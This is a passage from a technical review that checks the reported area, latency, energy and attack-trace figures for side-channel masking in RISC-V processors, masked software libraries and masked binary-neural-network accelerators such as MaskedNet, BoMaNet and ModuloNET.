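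A script converts the unprotected circuit into the masked one. It splits every signal except clock and reset into two shares, replaces the gates with masked versions, duplicates the registers, and adds logic in front of each register to refresh the masks with a new random bit every cycle. The masked gates contain no registers, so masking adds no clock cycles. Software runs unchanged. An ordinary AES program takes nearly 20 milliseconds at 65 MHz because the processor handles one bit at a time and spends 36 cycles on even a simple instruction.

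Gates without registers, such as Trichina's gadget, are vulnerable to glitches. Precharge logic reduces this problem by giving each signal two wires and setting both to the same value before every operation. During the operation, exactly one of the two wires switches, whether the bit is 0 or 1, which also makes the power draw depend less on the data.

The chip can also skip clock edges at random, which shifts operations in time and misaligns the traces. Stangherlin and Sachdev attacked the first byte of an AES key with several combinations of these defences:

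| Protection | Processor area (µm²) | Area ratio | Traces that revealed the key byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,509 | 1 | 375 |
| Masking | 22,967 | 6.5 | 6,200 |
| Masking and precharge logic | 44,426 | 12.7 | 375,000 |
| Masking, precharge logic and half of clock edges skipped | 44,426 | 12.7 | not found with 20 million |
| A quarter of clock edges skipped, no masking | 3,509 | 1 | 850,000 |

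The 20 million traces in the paper's abstract therefore reflect the combined effect of three defences. Masking alone made the processor 6.5 times as large and the attack about 17 times as hard. Adding precharge logic roughly doubled the area and multiplied the number of traces needed by 60.

Clock skipping gave far more protection with far less overhead. The clock generator and skipping logic take up 922 µm², about a quarter of the area of the unprotected processor, but no row of the table includes them. Skipping a quarter of the clock edges makes a program take a third longer, and it increased the number of traces needed by a factor of more than 2,000.

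An attacker can remove much of that protection by realigning the traces. Stangherlin and Sachdev did this with dynamic time warping, a method from speech recognition that stretches and compresses recordings until their features match. It reduced the number of traces needed from 850,000 to 60,000, although the computation took nearly ten times as long. Even then, clock skipping multiplied the number of traces needed by 160, about ten times the factor for masking.

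This poor result for masking comes from a version with known weaknesses. Proper first-order masking should defeat an attack on one value at a time, but this version failed after 6,200 traces. Glitches are the most likely cause, given how much precharge logic helped. Gates with registers might have done better, but they would have added cycles and required a redesign of the processor's timing, which Stangherlin and Sachdev wanted to avoid.

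The fully protected version resisted an attack with 20 million traces that were not realigned, but the team tried only two million realigned traces. If realignment reduces the number of traces needed by as much as it did on the unmasked processor, the two tests were about equally demanding. Neither test used a second-order attack, which is the obvious next step against masking with two shares. The team also ran no leakage test, because the processor is so slow that a long enough recording would have needed an enormous amount of oscilloscope memory.

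### What the area ratio leaves out

The ratio of 6.5 covers only the processor's logic. The masked version also needs a random number generator (2,735 µm²) and a unit that protects the memory (2,653 µm²). With both included, the ratio rises to 8.1 for masking and 14.2 for masking with precharge logic.

A working computer also needs memory, and on this chip the main memory and register file take up 50,225 µm², far more than the processor. Stangherlin and Sachdev avoid doubling this memory by XORing all stored data with a key that stays the same for one run of the program. Relative to the unprotected processor with its memory, the ratio is about 1.5 for masking and about 1.9 for masking with precharge logic. The ratios for this one chip therefore range from 1.5 to 14.2, and the low end should matter most to someone choosing a chip, because they pay for the memory too.

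The random number generator is small for the number of bits it supplies. Masking uses 243 random bits per cycle, or roughly 13 billion a second at 56 MHz, but the physical noise source supplies only 3.4 million raw bits a second. The generator feeds these into 80 bits of state and XORs pairs of the state bits to get its 243 outputs. Stangherlin and Sachdev argue that the outputs are good enough for masking but not for generating keys, which would need a significantly larger generator. A masked design that required independent random bits would have a higher overhead for the same logic.

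Two earlier projects masked 32-bit RISC-V processors on FPGAs. In *Concealing Secrets in Embedded Processors Designs* (2016), Gross, Jelinek and colleagues applied domain-oriented masking to a core called V-scale. De Mulder, Gummalla and Hutter (2019) used a threshold implementation. According to Stangherlin and Sachdev, who compare both with their own chip, the 2016 processor is only partly masked and was tested for leakage with up to 100 million traces, while the 2019 design was tested with up to three million. These counts are not directly comparable with the 20 million above, which come from an attempt to recover a key.

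### Masking only the cryptographic instructions

A processor can avoid most of this area by masking only the instructions that handle secrets. Srivastava, Porwal and Basu (2026), in *CryptRISC*, took this approach with CVA6, a 64-bit RISC-V core with a six-stage pipeline. They added the standard RISC-V instructions for ciphers and hash functions, together with a unit that identifies the kind of arithmetic each instruction uses and chooses Boolean, arithmetic or affine masking to suit it. (Affine masking multiplies the secret by one random value and adds another.)

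CryptRISC needs 1.86% more hardware than plain CVA6. Stangherlin and Sachdev's ratio of 6.5 is much higher, largely because the baselines differ. They masked everything in one of the smallest processors available, while CryptRISC protects a few instructions in a much larger one. CryptRISC would not protect a program that handles secrets with ordinary instructions, such as a neural network that multiplies and adds.

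Srivastava and colleagues also report that CryptRISC runs up to 6.8 times as fast as software. That speed comes from the cipher instructions, which would be fast without masking too, so it does not measure the overhead of masking. The useful baseline would be the same processor and instructions with masking switched off.

In the leakage tests, every score stayed below 4.5 and most stayed within ±2. The team tested instructions individually, which may miss leaks that occur when shares combine between instructions, for example when one share overwrites another in a register. It is also unclear whether existing programs could run unchanged. Srivastava and colleagues say the instruction encoding stays the same, but they also describe extending the instruction set to record the masking type and security level.

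### Masked software and instructions to speed it up

Most processors have no masking hardware, so software has to do the masking. It stores each secret in shares and replaces every operation with a longer sequence that works on the shares. This takes no extra silicon, but Agosta and colleagues put the slowdown from provably secure masking at 20 to 400 times. The figure of 141 times falls within that range by coincidence, so it would be believable for masked software on an ordinary CPU, but it is far off for a CPU with built-in protection.

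Much of the slowdown for AES comes from multiplication in a finite field, a form of arithmetic on bytes that ordinary processors have no instruction for. Software has to build each multiplication out of shifts and XORs or look up the result in a table. Masking also replaces each multiplication with several, as it does with AND gates.

Custom instructions can perform this step. In *Efficient Software Masking of AES through Instruction Set Extensions*, Cui and Balasch added finite-field instructions to a RISC-V core. The core grew by 3.3%, and masked AES ran 7.2 and 5.4 times as fast as in two masked versions written purely in software. These speedups do not measure how much slower masked AES remains than unmasked AES. For example, a 7.2-fold speedup would reduce a 20-fold slowdown from masking to 2.8-fold, and a 400-fold slowdown to 56-fold.

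Cui, Balasch and Verbauwhede report larger speedups in *Architectural Defenses against Hardware Attacks on RISC-V cores* for inner product masking, which combines the shares through a weighted sum instead of a plain XOR. Their instructions made field multiplication up to 24 times faster and the masked multiplication gadget up to 33 times faster, and a leakage test found no leakage. A whole cipher would speed up less. If the gadget accounted for 90% of the running time, making it 33 times faster would make the program only 7.9 times faster, because the other 10% would take as long as before.

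Masked software also depends on the processor to keep the shares apart. Even if the programmer puts two shares in different registers, one may overwrite the other in a hidden register in the pipeline. The programmer has to know where this can happen and insert instructions that prevent it. Gigerl, Primas and Mangard studied this problem on SweRV, a more complex RISC-V core, and found that software could be made secure with an overhead as low as 13%. That is far below the 20 to 400 times for masking itself, so the 13% is most likely the additional overhead of adapting already masked software to the processor.

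## Checking the cost of masked inference on programmable processors

Ganesan and colleagues correctly report that masked RISC-V inference takes 2 times as many clock cycles as unmasked inference, but this figure compares two modes of the same chip. Dubey and colleagues built the chip and counted the cycles it took to run a neural network with masking on and off. With masking off, the chip uses its masking hardware to speed up ordinary additions. Compared with a simpler chip without this hardware, masking would add only about 8% to the cycle count. It would also add area, which the figure of 2 leaves out.

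### An ordinary core with a masked coprocessor

The chip's processor core is PicoRV32, a small open-source RISC-V design with no masking. It passes the network's arithmetic to a masked coprocessor through five custom instructions. One gives the coprocessor the memory locations of the weights, biases and pixels, and another fetches the pixels from a host computer. The other three start an input, hidden or output layer, and each has a setting that turns masking on or off for that layer. Programmers call these instructions through a C library, which adds 328 bytes to a program.

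The coprocessor uses ModuloNET's modular arithmetic, with one adder datapath for each of the two arithmetic shares. Like ModuloNET, it leaves the weights unmasked, so a template attack might recover them when the core writes them to the memory it shares with the coprocessor.

The figure of 2 therefore applies only to the neural network operations that the coprocessor handles. Any other program on this chip runs unprotected on the ordinary core.

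### Where the factor of 2 comes from

The test network is a BNN with 64 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and 10 outputs. It takes 4,997 cycles with masking off and 10,150 with masking on, a ratio of 2.03. The paper also gives an "increase" of 2.077×, which doesn't quite match these counts. That figure must be a ratio too, since an increase of 2.077 times would put the masked run above 15,000 cycles.

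The network needs 64 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 10 = 8,832 additions. With masking on, each addition occupies both datapaths, so the additions take 8,832 cycles. With masking off, the datapaths split the additions and finish them in 4,416 cycles. Everything else takes 1,318 cycles with masking and 581 without.

An unprotected design with one datapath would need 8,832 cycles for the additions. If everything else still took 581 cycles, the total would be 9,413:

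| Unprotected baseline | Datapaths | Cycles | Ratio for the masked run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same chip with masking off | 2 | 4,997 | 2.03 |
| A simpler chip (estimated) | 1 | 9,413 | 1.08 |

The estimate is slightly high because a single datapath would not have to combine two partial sums for each neuron. Without those 138 cycles, the ratio would be 1.09.

Both baselines are valid. The ratio of 1.08 measures how much longer a user would wait if a designer added masking to a one-datapath chip and accepted the extra area. The ratio of 2.03 measures how much masking slows the chip when the number of adders stays the same. The second comparison is more useful for a design like this one, because a plain adder is so small that a designer who did not need masking could easily add a second one.

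### Area, clock speed and energy

The neural network unit uses 2,883 of the chip's 4,797 LUTs and 3,118 of its 3,981 flip-flops. Dubey and colleagues give no area for an unmasked version, so there is no exact area ratio to report alongside the factor of 2, but their figures do set an upper limit. An unprotected chip would still need the other 1,914 LUTs and 863 flip-flops, plus some kind of neural network unit. Masking therefore multiplies the chip's LUTs by less than about 2.5 and its flip-flops by less than about 4.6.

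Both modes run on one chip at the same clock speed, so the cycle ratio is also the time ratio. A chip built without masking might run at a higher clock speed, which would raise the ratio. The paper gives no energy figure either, but its averaged traces show higher power during masked layers, when the random number generators and masked circuits are active. A masked layer takes about twice as long as an unmasked one and draws more power, so it uses more than twice the energy.

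All of these figures are for a BNN. Dubey and colleagues also describe how to mask an 8-bit network on the same hardware but report no cycle counts for it.

### What the tests covered

A correlation attack on the activation function succeeded after 6,000 traces with masking off, but failed with a million traces with masking on. The leakage test used a million traces in each of its two groups, so it could detect a difference between their averages as small as about 0.006 standard deviations.

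Even with every layer masked, the scores passed 4.5 during the input layer because the coprocessor loads each pixel unmasked before splitting it into shares. This leak doesn't help an attacker who already knows the input, but it could hide a more serious one at the same moment, so the team also tested a version with shares prepared in advance.

A test that compares fixed and random inputs can't show whether the unmasked weights leak as the chip loads them, because the weights are the same in both groups.

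### Masking only some layers

The chip can save time by leaving some layers unmasked, since an unmasked layer runs about twice as fast as a masked one. Dubey and colleagues compare this to how some cryptographic designers mask only the first and last rounds of AES. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because each value in the middle rounds of AES depends on too many key bits for an attacker to guess. In a neural network, an attacker who controls the input can set most of the pixels to zero, so that a neuron's output depends on only a few weights.

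The team's own attack sets 56 of the 64 pixels to zero, which leaves eight binary weights to guess, or 256 combinations. For each combination, the attacker predicts the neuron's one-bit output and compares the predictions with the traces.

The same attack may work on a masked layer if the next layer is unmasked. Suppose a designer masks the first layer but not the second. The second layer takes unmasked inputs, so the coprocessor recombines the shares of the first layer's outputs. This exposes the bit that the attacker wants to predict, slightly later than before. The coprocessor first combines the bit with a second-layer weight, which may invert it, but the inversion is the same on every run and only changes the sign of the correlation. Once the attacker has the first layer's weights, they can use an ordinary correlation attack on the second layer. Dubey and colleagues ran leakage tests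 on partly masked networks but did not try this attack.

The table applies this reasoning to the test network, counting only the cycles for additions:

| Masking | Cycles for additions | Ratio to no masking | Weights a correlation attack might recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 8,832 | 2.00 | None |
| All except the first layer | 6,784 | 1.54 | First layer |
| All except the second layer | 6,784 | 1.54 | First and second layers |
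| All except the output layer | 8,512 | 1.93 | None directly |
| Output layer only | 4,736 | 1.07 | First and second layers |

Unmasking the first layer saves exactly as much as unmasking the second, but exposes only half as many weights. Unmasking the output layer saves less than 4%, though it seems safe against this attack, because the attacker would have to guess the weights of two masked layers together to predict the output layer's inputs.

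Selective masking works best when some of the weights are already public. Many developers start from a published network and retrain only the last layers on their own data, a method called transfer learning. If only the output layer of the test network were private, masking it alone would increase the number of additions by about 7% and leave no secret weights exposed. Selective masking saves much less computation for a network trained from scratch with one large first layer. In a BNN with 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, the first layer holds 98.7% of the weights, so leaving it unmasked would expose nearly all of them.

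### Masking in software alone

Software can mask a neural network without special hardware. *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues, 2022) describes a C library that does this for ordinary multi-bit networks. The library stores each number as a 32-bit integer with six bits for the fraction.

Unlike the RISC-V coprocessor, the library masks the weights as well as the inputs. Multiplying a masked weight by a masked input therefore takes four products. As with a masked AND gate, adding them in the wrong order could reveal a secret. The library avoids this by starting one running sum at a random number r and the other at −r. One such pair is enough for the whole weighted sum, however many inputs the neuron has.

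Multiplying two numbers with six fractional bits gives a result with twelve, so the program discards six by shifting each share separately. This can make the result off by one in the last place and occasionally gives a completely wrong value. To apply ReLU, the program converts the sum to Boolean shares, extracts the sign bit, converts that bit back to arithmetic shares and multiplies it by the sum.

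Athanasiou and colleagues count the basic operations in each step. For one neuron with 784 inputs, their formulas give:

| Step | Unmasked operations | Masked operations |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1,568 | 6,272 |
| Bias and truncation | 2 | 10 |
| ReLU | 2 | 174 |
| Total | 1,572 | 6,456 |

Masked ReLU takes 87 times as many operations as unmasked ReLU, but it runs only once per neuron and accounts for less than 3% of the masked operations. Masking raises the total operation count by a factor of 4.1. The measured slowdown for such networks is larger, about 5.5, probably because the count ignores memory access, and masked code has to load and store twice as many values.

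Masking slows a neural network by less than the factor of 20 to 400 that Agosta and colleagues give for provably secure masking of ciphers. Part of the reason is that most of a network's work is ordinary multiplication and addition, which processors already do quickly on arithmetic shares.

### The cost of random numbers

Most of the cost in the library's first version came from random numbers. A layer with 784 inputs and 512 neurons needed 406,016 of them for each image, most of them to mask the weights again. An improved version needs only nine, because it uses one random number to mask all the weights in a layer and reuses the others across neurons. These are the cycle counts on a desktop Intel i7:

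| Network | Unmasked cycles (millions) | Ratio, first version | Ratio with reused random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 7.0 | 31.7 | 5.5 |
| BNN with 512 hidden neurons | 3.6 | 31.6 | 5.4 |
| Smaller convolutional network | 6.2 | 8.0 | 3.4 |
| Larger convolutional network | 58.8 | 4.1 | 2.4 |

The "2–5" times slowdown in the paper's abstract therefore applies only when the program reuses its random numbers. Convolutional networks slow down less because they apply the same few weights across the whole image, which leaves fewer weights to mask. Athanasiou and colleagues also credit better use of the processor's cache.

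Reusing a mask doesn't weaken the security proof, which covers attackers who see one value at a time. But on a real processor, the power draw can depend on two values at once when one replaces the other in a register or on a bus. Suppose two eight-bit weights are both 3, and the program masks both by subtracting 200 modulo 256. Both shares are then 59, so no bits flip when one replaces the other. If the second weight is 5, its share is 61 and two bits flip. Averaged over all possible masks, the number of flips is zero for equal weights and about two for 3 and 5, so the power draw reveals something about how the weights differ. With independent masks, the average would be four in both cases.

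Athanasiou and colleagues treat leaks of this kind as a separate question. Programmers may struggle to rule them out, because processor makers rarely publish design details. Zeitschner and Moradi (2026), in *CoMEMS*, warn that developers of masked software are often unaware of hardware features that can undermine it.

The improved version passed a leakage test with a million traces on an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller. The test network had only two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, which kept the traces short but still used most of the gadgets. A PC supplied the random numbers, so the test did not cover an on-device random number generator.

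### How far the software figures carry over

Nearly all the timings come from the desktop processor, although the people who need this protection mostly use microcontrollers. On the Cortex-M4, Athanasiou and colleagues timed one small network, which they had to reduce to 250 inputs to fit in memory. Masking slowed it by a factor of 5.6, the same as for a similar network on the desktop. The BNN's masked run of 19.7 million cycles was also measured on the desktop, though Dubey and colleagues later list it as a microcontroller result.

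Memory may be a bigger obstacle than time. Storing each weight as two 32-bit shares takes eight bytes, which is twice as much as in the library's unmasked version and eight times as much as in an ordinary 8-bit network. The BNN in the table has about 407,000 weights, which would take 3.3 megabytes, while the microcontroller in the leakage test has one megabyte of flash memory.

The unmasked baseline is also slow. It takes about nine cycles per weight on a processor that can multiply eight 32-bit numbers with one instruction. Well-optimized code would make the baseline much faster, and masking might slow that code by a different factor. The BNN's baseline is especially poor because the library stores weights of +1 and −1 as 32-bit numbers and multiplies by them. If the baseline were software written for binary weights, the ratio would probably be well above 5.4.

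Masking changed the accuracy by −0.33 to +0.19 percentage points. The BNN classified only 57.6% of the handwritten digits correctly even without masking, so it is more useful as a timing test than as a working classifier.

### Finding the sign with a table

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a newer software method for BNNs in *ARMOR*. They report that it performs 42% better than the library by Athanasiou and colleagues and that masking causes no loss of accuracy.

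ARMOR speeds up the activation function and the search for the largest output, the two steps that depend on the sign of a masked number. The older library finds the sign by converting the whole number to Boolean shares, one bit at a time. ARMOR instead extracts the sign bit with lookup tables.

A four-bit example shows how a program can use a table to find a number's sign without revealing the number. In arithmetic modulo 16, −3 is stored as 13, which could be split into shares of 9 and 4. The program draws a random bit, say 1. For every possible first share from 0 to 15, it adds 4, takes the top bit of the sum, XORs it with the random bit and stores the result. Entry 9 holds 0, because 9 + 4 = 13 has a top bit of 1, and 1 XOR 1 is 0. The program then reads entry 9. That 0 and the random bit 1 are the two Boolean shares of the sign, and their XOR is 1, which means negative. The program fills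 the table in the same order whatever the secret is, and the entry it reads depends only on a random share.

A full table for 32-bit numbers would need more than four billion entries, so practical methods split each number into small chunks. These methods are easy to get wrong. Van Beirendonck, D'Anvers and Verbauwhede compare several table-based conversions from arithmetic to Boolean shares and mark one early method as incorrect and another as insecure.

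Faster sign extraction can't explain the whole 42% if that figure covers a complete run. ARMOR's test network has 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. The operation counts above put the activation function at less than 3% of the masked work in a network of that size, so even eliminating it would save very little. The rest probably comes from other changes. Shin and colleagues also removed gadgets that reduced accuracy. Truncation was likely one of them, since it is the only gadget in the older library that can return a wrong value, and a network with weights of +1 and −1 doesn't need it.

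The 42% could mean that ARMOR takes 42% fewer cycles or that it runs 1.42 times as fast. If the comparison is with the improved version of the older library, and the unmasked baseline is the same, the slowdown from masking falls from 5.4 to about 3.2 on the first reading and 3.8 on the second. If the comparison is with the library's first version, the slowdown would still be about 18 or 22.

The published code for *ARMOR* measures cycles on ordinary Intel and AMD processors, so the improvement may differ on a microcontroller, where memory for lookup tables is scarce. In the expected results listed in the accompanying notes for 10,000 handwritten digits, the masked network matches the unmasked one in every layer, which supports the claim that masking doesn't reduce accuracy. Both networks misclassify 1,097 of the digits, an error rate of 11%, compared with 1.23% for ModuloNET's larger network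 on the same kind of images.

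## Checking the cost of masked neural network accelerators

The figures usually quoted for masked neural network accelerators, up to 2.8 times the latency and 5.9 times the area, come from two different designs. The 2.8 comes from *MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020), but its results table gives 2.27. The 5.9 comes from BoMaNet, which runs only about 3% slower than its baseline. That figure is correct, but the baseline is a very small circuit, and the same kind of masking would add far more overhead on a fast accelerator. Masking may increase energy use more than latency or area. A chip by Maji and colleagues, the only design here with a published energy figure, has an area overhead of 64% and an energy overhead of 5.5 times.

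### MaskedNet's latency and area

MaskedNet is a BNN that recognizes handwritten digits. It has 784 input pixels, three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and ten outputs. The unprotected version uses a tree of adders to sum all the pixels for a neuron in parallel. The first stage adds the pixels in pairs, the next adds those sums in pairs, and the tenth produces the total. A new neuron can enter the tree every cycle, so the network's 3,082 neurons take 3,192 cycles.

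The masked version splits each pixel into two arithmetic shares and sends them through the same tree one after the other. The weights stay unmasked. Two passes would take 6,384 cycles, but the paper's table lists 7,248, or 2.27 times the baseline. The other 864 cycles probably go to loading random numbers at the start and to the activation function, which now computes a masked carry one bit at a time over 19 cycles. Dubey and colleagues give a ratio of 2.8 in their abstract, but this contradicts both their table and their text, which describes the latency as "approximately doubled".

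Masking multiplies the number of LUTs by 2.7, the number of flip-flops by 1.8, and their total by 2.3. This is a large increase for a design that doesn't duplicate its adder tree. Dubey and colleagues attribute the extra LUTs mainly to the masked activation function and to the circuits that convert Boolean shares to arithmetic ones. But the design has only 512 of these converters, each producing about six bits, so they should account for about 3,000 of the 35,000 extra LUTs. The activation function has only 19 stages, so much of the rest probably comes from the adder tree, where MaskedNet adds special logic to each of the 783 adders to hide the sign bit.

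The sign bit needs hiding because MaskedNet uses ordinary signed integers, so the sign of a share reveals roughly how bright the pixel is. The extra logic is a form of precharge logic, the technique Stangherlin and Sachdev combined with masking in their processor. It makes the power draw depend less on the sign bit but leaves the bit unmasked. Dubey and colleagues chose it because masking the sign bit would have increased the overhead significantly.

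### How far MaskedNet's protection goes

The team disabled masking by switching off the design's random number generators, and the attack then succeeded with 200 traces. With the generators on, it failed with 100,000, which suggests that masking made the attack more than 500 times as hard. But a second-order attack on the masked activation function needed only 3,700 traces, about 18 times as many as the attack without masking. The team ran the second-order attack to show that their measurements could detect a leak, and it does show that, but a real attacker could run it too.

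Dubey and colleagues note that their board had very little noise and that all the attacks would need more traces on a real device. The increase would be largest for the second-order attack, because it compounds the noise of two readings. A factor of 18 is therefore probably too low for a noisier device.

The team needed about 45,000 traces to attack the weights in the unprotected version's adder tree, far more than the figure of 200, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 200 may apply only to the activation function, which the second-order attack also targets. If so, the failed attack with 100,000 traces is weak evidence that masking protects the adder tree, since that is only about twice as many traces as the attack on the unmasked tree needed.

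The hidden sign bit does leak. The testers sorted 100,000 traces by the bit, and after 40,000 traces they could tell the two groups apart. An attacker can't sort traces this way without knowing the masks, but can sort them by pixel value. A share of a bright pixel is positive 75% of the time, and a share of a dark pixel 25% of the time. Sorting by pixel therefore halves the difference between the two groups' averages, and detecting the smaller difference takes about four times as many traces, roughly 160,000. The first-order attacks stopped at 100,000, so they could easily have missed this leak.

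### BoMaNet's latency and area

BoMaNet, published later in 2020, uses Boolean shares to mask all of each sum, including the sign bit. Its network is almost the same size as MaskedNet's, with 1,010 neurons in each hidden layer, but the hardware is very different. The unprotected version has one adder, which performs the network's 2,842,140 additions one at a time in about 2.85 million cycles.

The masked adder takes about 100 cycles to produce a sum, and BoMaNet avoids the wait by working on 101 neurons in rotation. The hidden layers have 1,010 neurons, a multiple of 101, so that they fill the rotation. The output layer accounts for only 0.4% of the additions, but it has just ten neurons, which leaves 91 of the 101 places empty. It therefore takes 1,010 × 101 = 102,010 cycles instead of 10,100. The difference is 3.2% of the total, which accounts for nearly all of the 3.5% slowdown that Dubey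 and colleagues report.

The 3.5% overhead applies only to wide layers, and a network with narrow layers would slow down much more. The test network for the RISC-V coprocessor has no layer with more than 64 neurons. Its 8,832 additions would take 8,832 cycles on an unprotected design with one adder and 192 × 101 = 19,392 cycles on BoMaNet's masked adder, which is 2.2 times as many.

### Why one design is slower and the other larger

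The two designs start from opposite baselines:

| | MaskedNet | BoMaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Adders in the unprotected version | 783 | 1 |
| LUTs and flip-flops, unprotected | 39,029 | 2,958 |
| LUTs and flip-flops, masked | 88,798 | 17,457 |
| Area ratio | 2.3 | 5.9 |
| Cycles, unprotected | 3,192 | 2.85 million |
| Cycles, masked | 7,248 | 2.94 million |
| Latency ratio | 2.27 | 1.03 |

MaskedNet's adder tree is its largest component. A second tree would have let the chip process both shares at once, but it would have taken up most of the area of the entire unprotected design. Dubey and colleagues instead reused the same tree for both shares, which doubled the latency.

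In BoMaNet, the unmasked adder takes only 10 LUTs, so reusing it saves almost nothing. Boolean masking replaces it with an adder of 954 LUTs and adds thousands more to store the unfinished sums. The area ratio is high because the rest of the unprotected circuit is small too. But masking adds only 14,499 LUTs and flip-flops to BoMaNet, compared with 49,769 to MaskedNet.

BoMaNet's area ratio is only 5.9 because it has just one adder to mask. The ratio would be much higher in a parallel design such as MaskedNet, which has 783 adders that are on average about half as wide as BoMaNet's. Replacing them all with Boolean masked adders would take roughly 370,000 LUTs, about 18 times as many as the whole unprotected MaskedNet design.

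Both area ratios leave out memory. BoMaNet needs 163 blocks of memory with or without masking, because the weights stay unmasked and the extra shares of the neurons' outputs fit into existing space. The weights alone take about 2.8 million bits. On a custom chip, memory of that size would probably be larger than all the logic, which would bring the area ratio for the whole accelerator well below 5.9. Masking increases MaskedNet's memory from 81 blocks to 111, to hold random numbers and the additional shares.

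Neither paper gives an energy figure. Both report latency in cycles and measurements made at 24 MHz, but neither gives the maximum clock frequency of each version, so the ratios of running time are unknown.

### BoMaNet's leakage tests

Dubey and colleagues tested BoMaNet with two million traces, 20 times as many as in the attacks on MaskedNet. A trace of the full run has 15 million points, so recording took a week, the data filled 28 terabytes, and each plot of the scores took three days to compute.

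The paper reports that the scores stayed within ±4.5 except during an initial phase, when the chip loads the pixels. This is surprising because, if the 15 million points were independent, chance alone would push about 100 of them past 4.5. Neighbouring points tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the expected number, but a run of nearly three million cycles should still produce some false alarms. The paper doesn't comment on this.

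A second-order test on the full design found no leak with a million traces. Two shares can't prevent second-order leakage, so the test wasn't sensitive enough to detect it. A longer test was not practical, so separate tests covered the masked AND gate. The leak from a single gate was too weak to detect even with ten million traces. With 32 copies running side by side on the same inputs, a test with 500,000 traces revealed a second-order leak but no first-order one. This supports the claim of first-order security for the gate, but it doesn't show how many traces a second-order attack on the whole accelerator would need.

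### A faster adder and the figure of 4.7

In the extended version of BoMaNet, Dubey and colleagues replaced the masked adder with the faster Kogge–Stone design. They report that this lowered the "area-delay overhead" from 5.4 to 4.7 times. These numbers are really ratios of LUTs alone. They include neither the flip-flops nor the latency, although the latency changes them only slightly:

| What the ratio includes | Original adder | Kogge–Stone adder |
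|---|---|---|
| LUTs | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| LUTs × latency | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| LUTs and flip-flops | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| LUTs and flip-flops × latency | 6.1 | 5.7 |

(The first ratio for the Kogge–Stone adder is 4.76, which the paper cuts to 4.7 instead of rounding it to 4.8.)

Dubey and colleagues say they count LUTs because these run out first on their FPGA, which has eight flip-flops for every four LUTs. This is reasonable for that FPGA, since the spare flip-flops would otherwise go unused. On a custom chip every flip-flop takes up silicon, so the last row is closer to the overhead a chip designer would see.

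The new adder cuts the design's LUTs by 11% and its flip-flops by 3%. The latency is still 2.94 million cycles, 3% above the unprotected baseline, but the masked network is now larger. With the faster adder, it has 1,023 neurons in each hidden layer, while the baseline still has 1,010. The larger network needs 2.2% more additions, which accounts for most of the 3%. If the networks were the same size, masking would add less than 1% to the latency, because the shorter rotation leaves fewer empty places in the output layer.

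The team tested this version less thoroughly than the original. They recorded only two short windows, one at the change from the input layer to the first hidden layer and one covering the output layer. They lowered the clock to 1.5 MHz and sampled more often, which makes glitches easier to detect. The scores again exceeded 4.5 in the input layer but stayed within the limits elsewhere. The windows included each kind of computation, but the test could miss a leak that occurs only outside them.

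### What ModuloNET gains from modular arithmetic

ModuloNET uses arithmetic shares and modular arithmetic, which avoid both BoMaNet's large masked adder and MaskedNet's sign leak. Its network has the same number of neurons as MaskedNet's, and its hardware adds one pixel per cycle, as BoMaNet's does.

Dubey and colleagues report that ModuloNET uses 3 times the LUTs and 4.5 times the flip-flops of an unprotected design, compared with 5.4 and 6.8 times for BoMaNet. The ModuloNET abstract gives the savings over BoMaNet as 42.6% of the LUTs and 34.2% of the flip-flops, but the introduction swaps the two percentages. The abstract is almost certainly right, because its percentages imply that ModuloNET uses about 10,660 LUTs and flip-flops in total, close to the 10,644 that Dubey and Aysu later list. That total is about 3.6 times the unprotected design's.

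ModuloNET has a latency of 2.91 million cycles, and the network needs 2,910,208 additions, so masking adds almost no cycles. An ordinary adder finishes each sum before the next pixel arrives, so ModuloNET doesn't have to rotate between neurons. Narrow layers should therefore slow it much less than they would BoMaNet.

ModuloNET uses less area and has lower latency than BoMaNet, but loses a little accuracy. The owner also has to train the network for modular arithmetic, so an existing BNN may not work on the chip unchanged.

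The team tested the gadgets separately and then the full design, using a million traces in each of the two groups. Dubey and Aysu say that other researchers have since extended the gadgets to cover transitions, the leaks that occur when one share overwrites another in a register. ModuloNET's area figures do not include this extension.

### Leakage while the pixels load

BoMaNet, its extended version, ModuloNET and the RISC-V coprocessor all show leakage while the chip loads the input. Dubey and colleagues consider this leakage harmless because only the weights are secret.

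This argument is less convincing for BoMaNet than for ModuloNET. In BoMaNet's first layer, a masked multiplexer takes the unmasked pixel p, its negative −p and a random mask. The weight selects p or −p, and the mask hides the result. This happens inside a lookup table, which Dubey and colleagues assume produces its output in a single step. If the mask arrives late, the output could briefly be unmasked p or −p, and an attacker who knows p could learn the weight.

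The assumption may be wrong, because the team's masked AND gates leaked when packed into lookup tables. The multiplexer is a different function and may not leak in the same way. The leakage test can't show whether it does, because the known pixels already push the scores past 4.5 at the moment when a leak from the multiplexer would appear. The first layer is a sizeable part of the computation, with 28% of BoMaNet's additions.

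ModuloNET splits the pixel into shares before applying the weight, so the intended design never combines the weight with an unmasked pixel. However, its security proof assumes that the attacker can't probe the circuit that loads the pixel, the mask and the weight and produces the shares. Dubey and Aysu describe this as a common assumption in proofs of masked hardware. The proof therefore doesn't cover this circuit, which the leakage test can't assess either.

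BoMaNet's two million traces do not yet support a claim about the first layer, because the test included the leak from the pixels. Supporting that claim would require a test without this leak, like the second test on the RISC-V coprocessor, and preferably one that isolates the masked multiplexer.

### A masked chip with an energy figure

Maji and colleagues built their accelerator as a custom chip, which they describe in *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures*. The accelerator takes up 0.159 square millimetres in a 28-nanometre process and runs at 125 MHz. Its masking is a threshold implementation, which needs at least three shares for an AND gate.

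The chip protects more than the FPGA designs do. It keeps the inputs secret as well as the model, which would matter for a medical device or a home camera. It also encrypts the model's parameters and defends the inputs against horizontal attacks, which compare many moments within one trace. These attacks matter because an attacker may get only one recording of a private input and so can't average over many runs.

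Maji and colleagues report an area overhead of 64% and an energy overhead of 5.5 times, with security beyond two million traces. The 64% is an increase, so the area ratio is 1.64. The 5.5 is probably a ratio, but if it is an increase, the energy ratio is 6.5.

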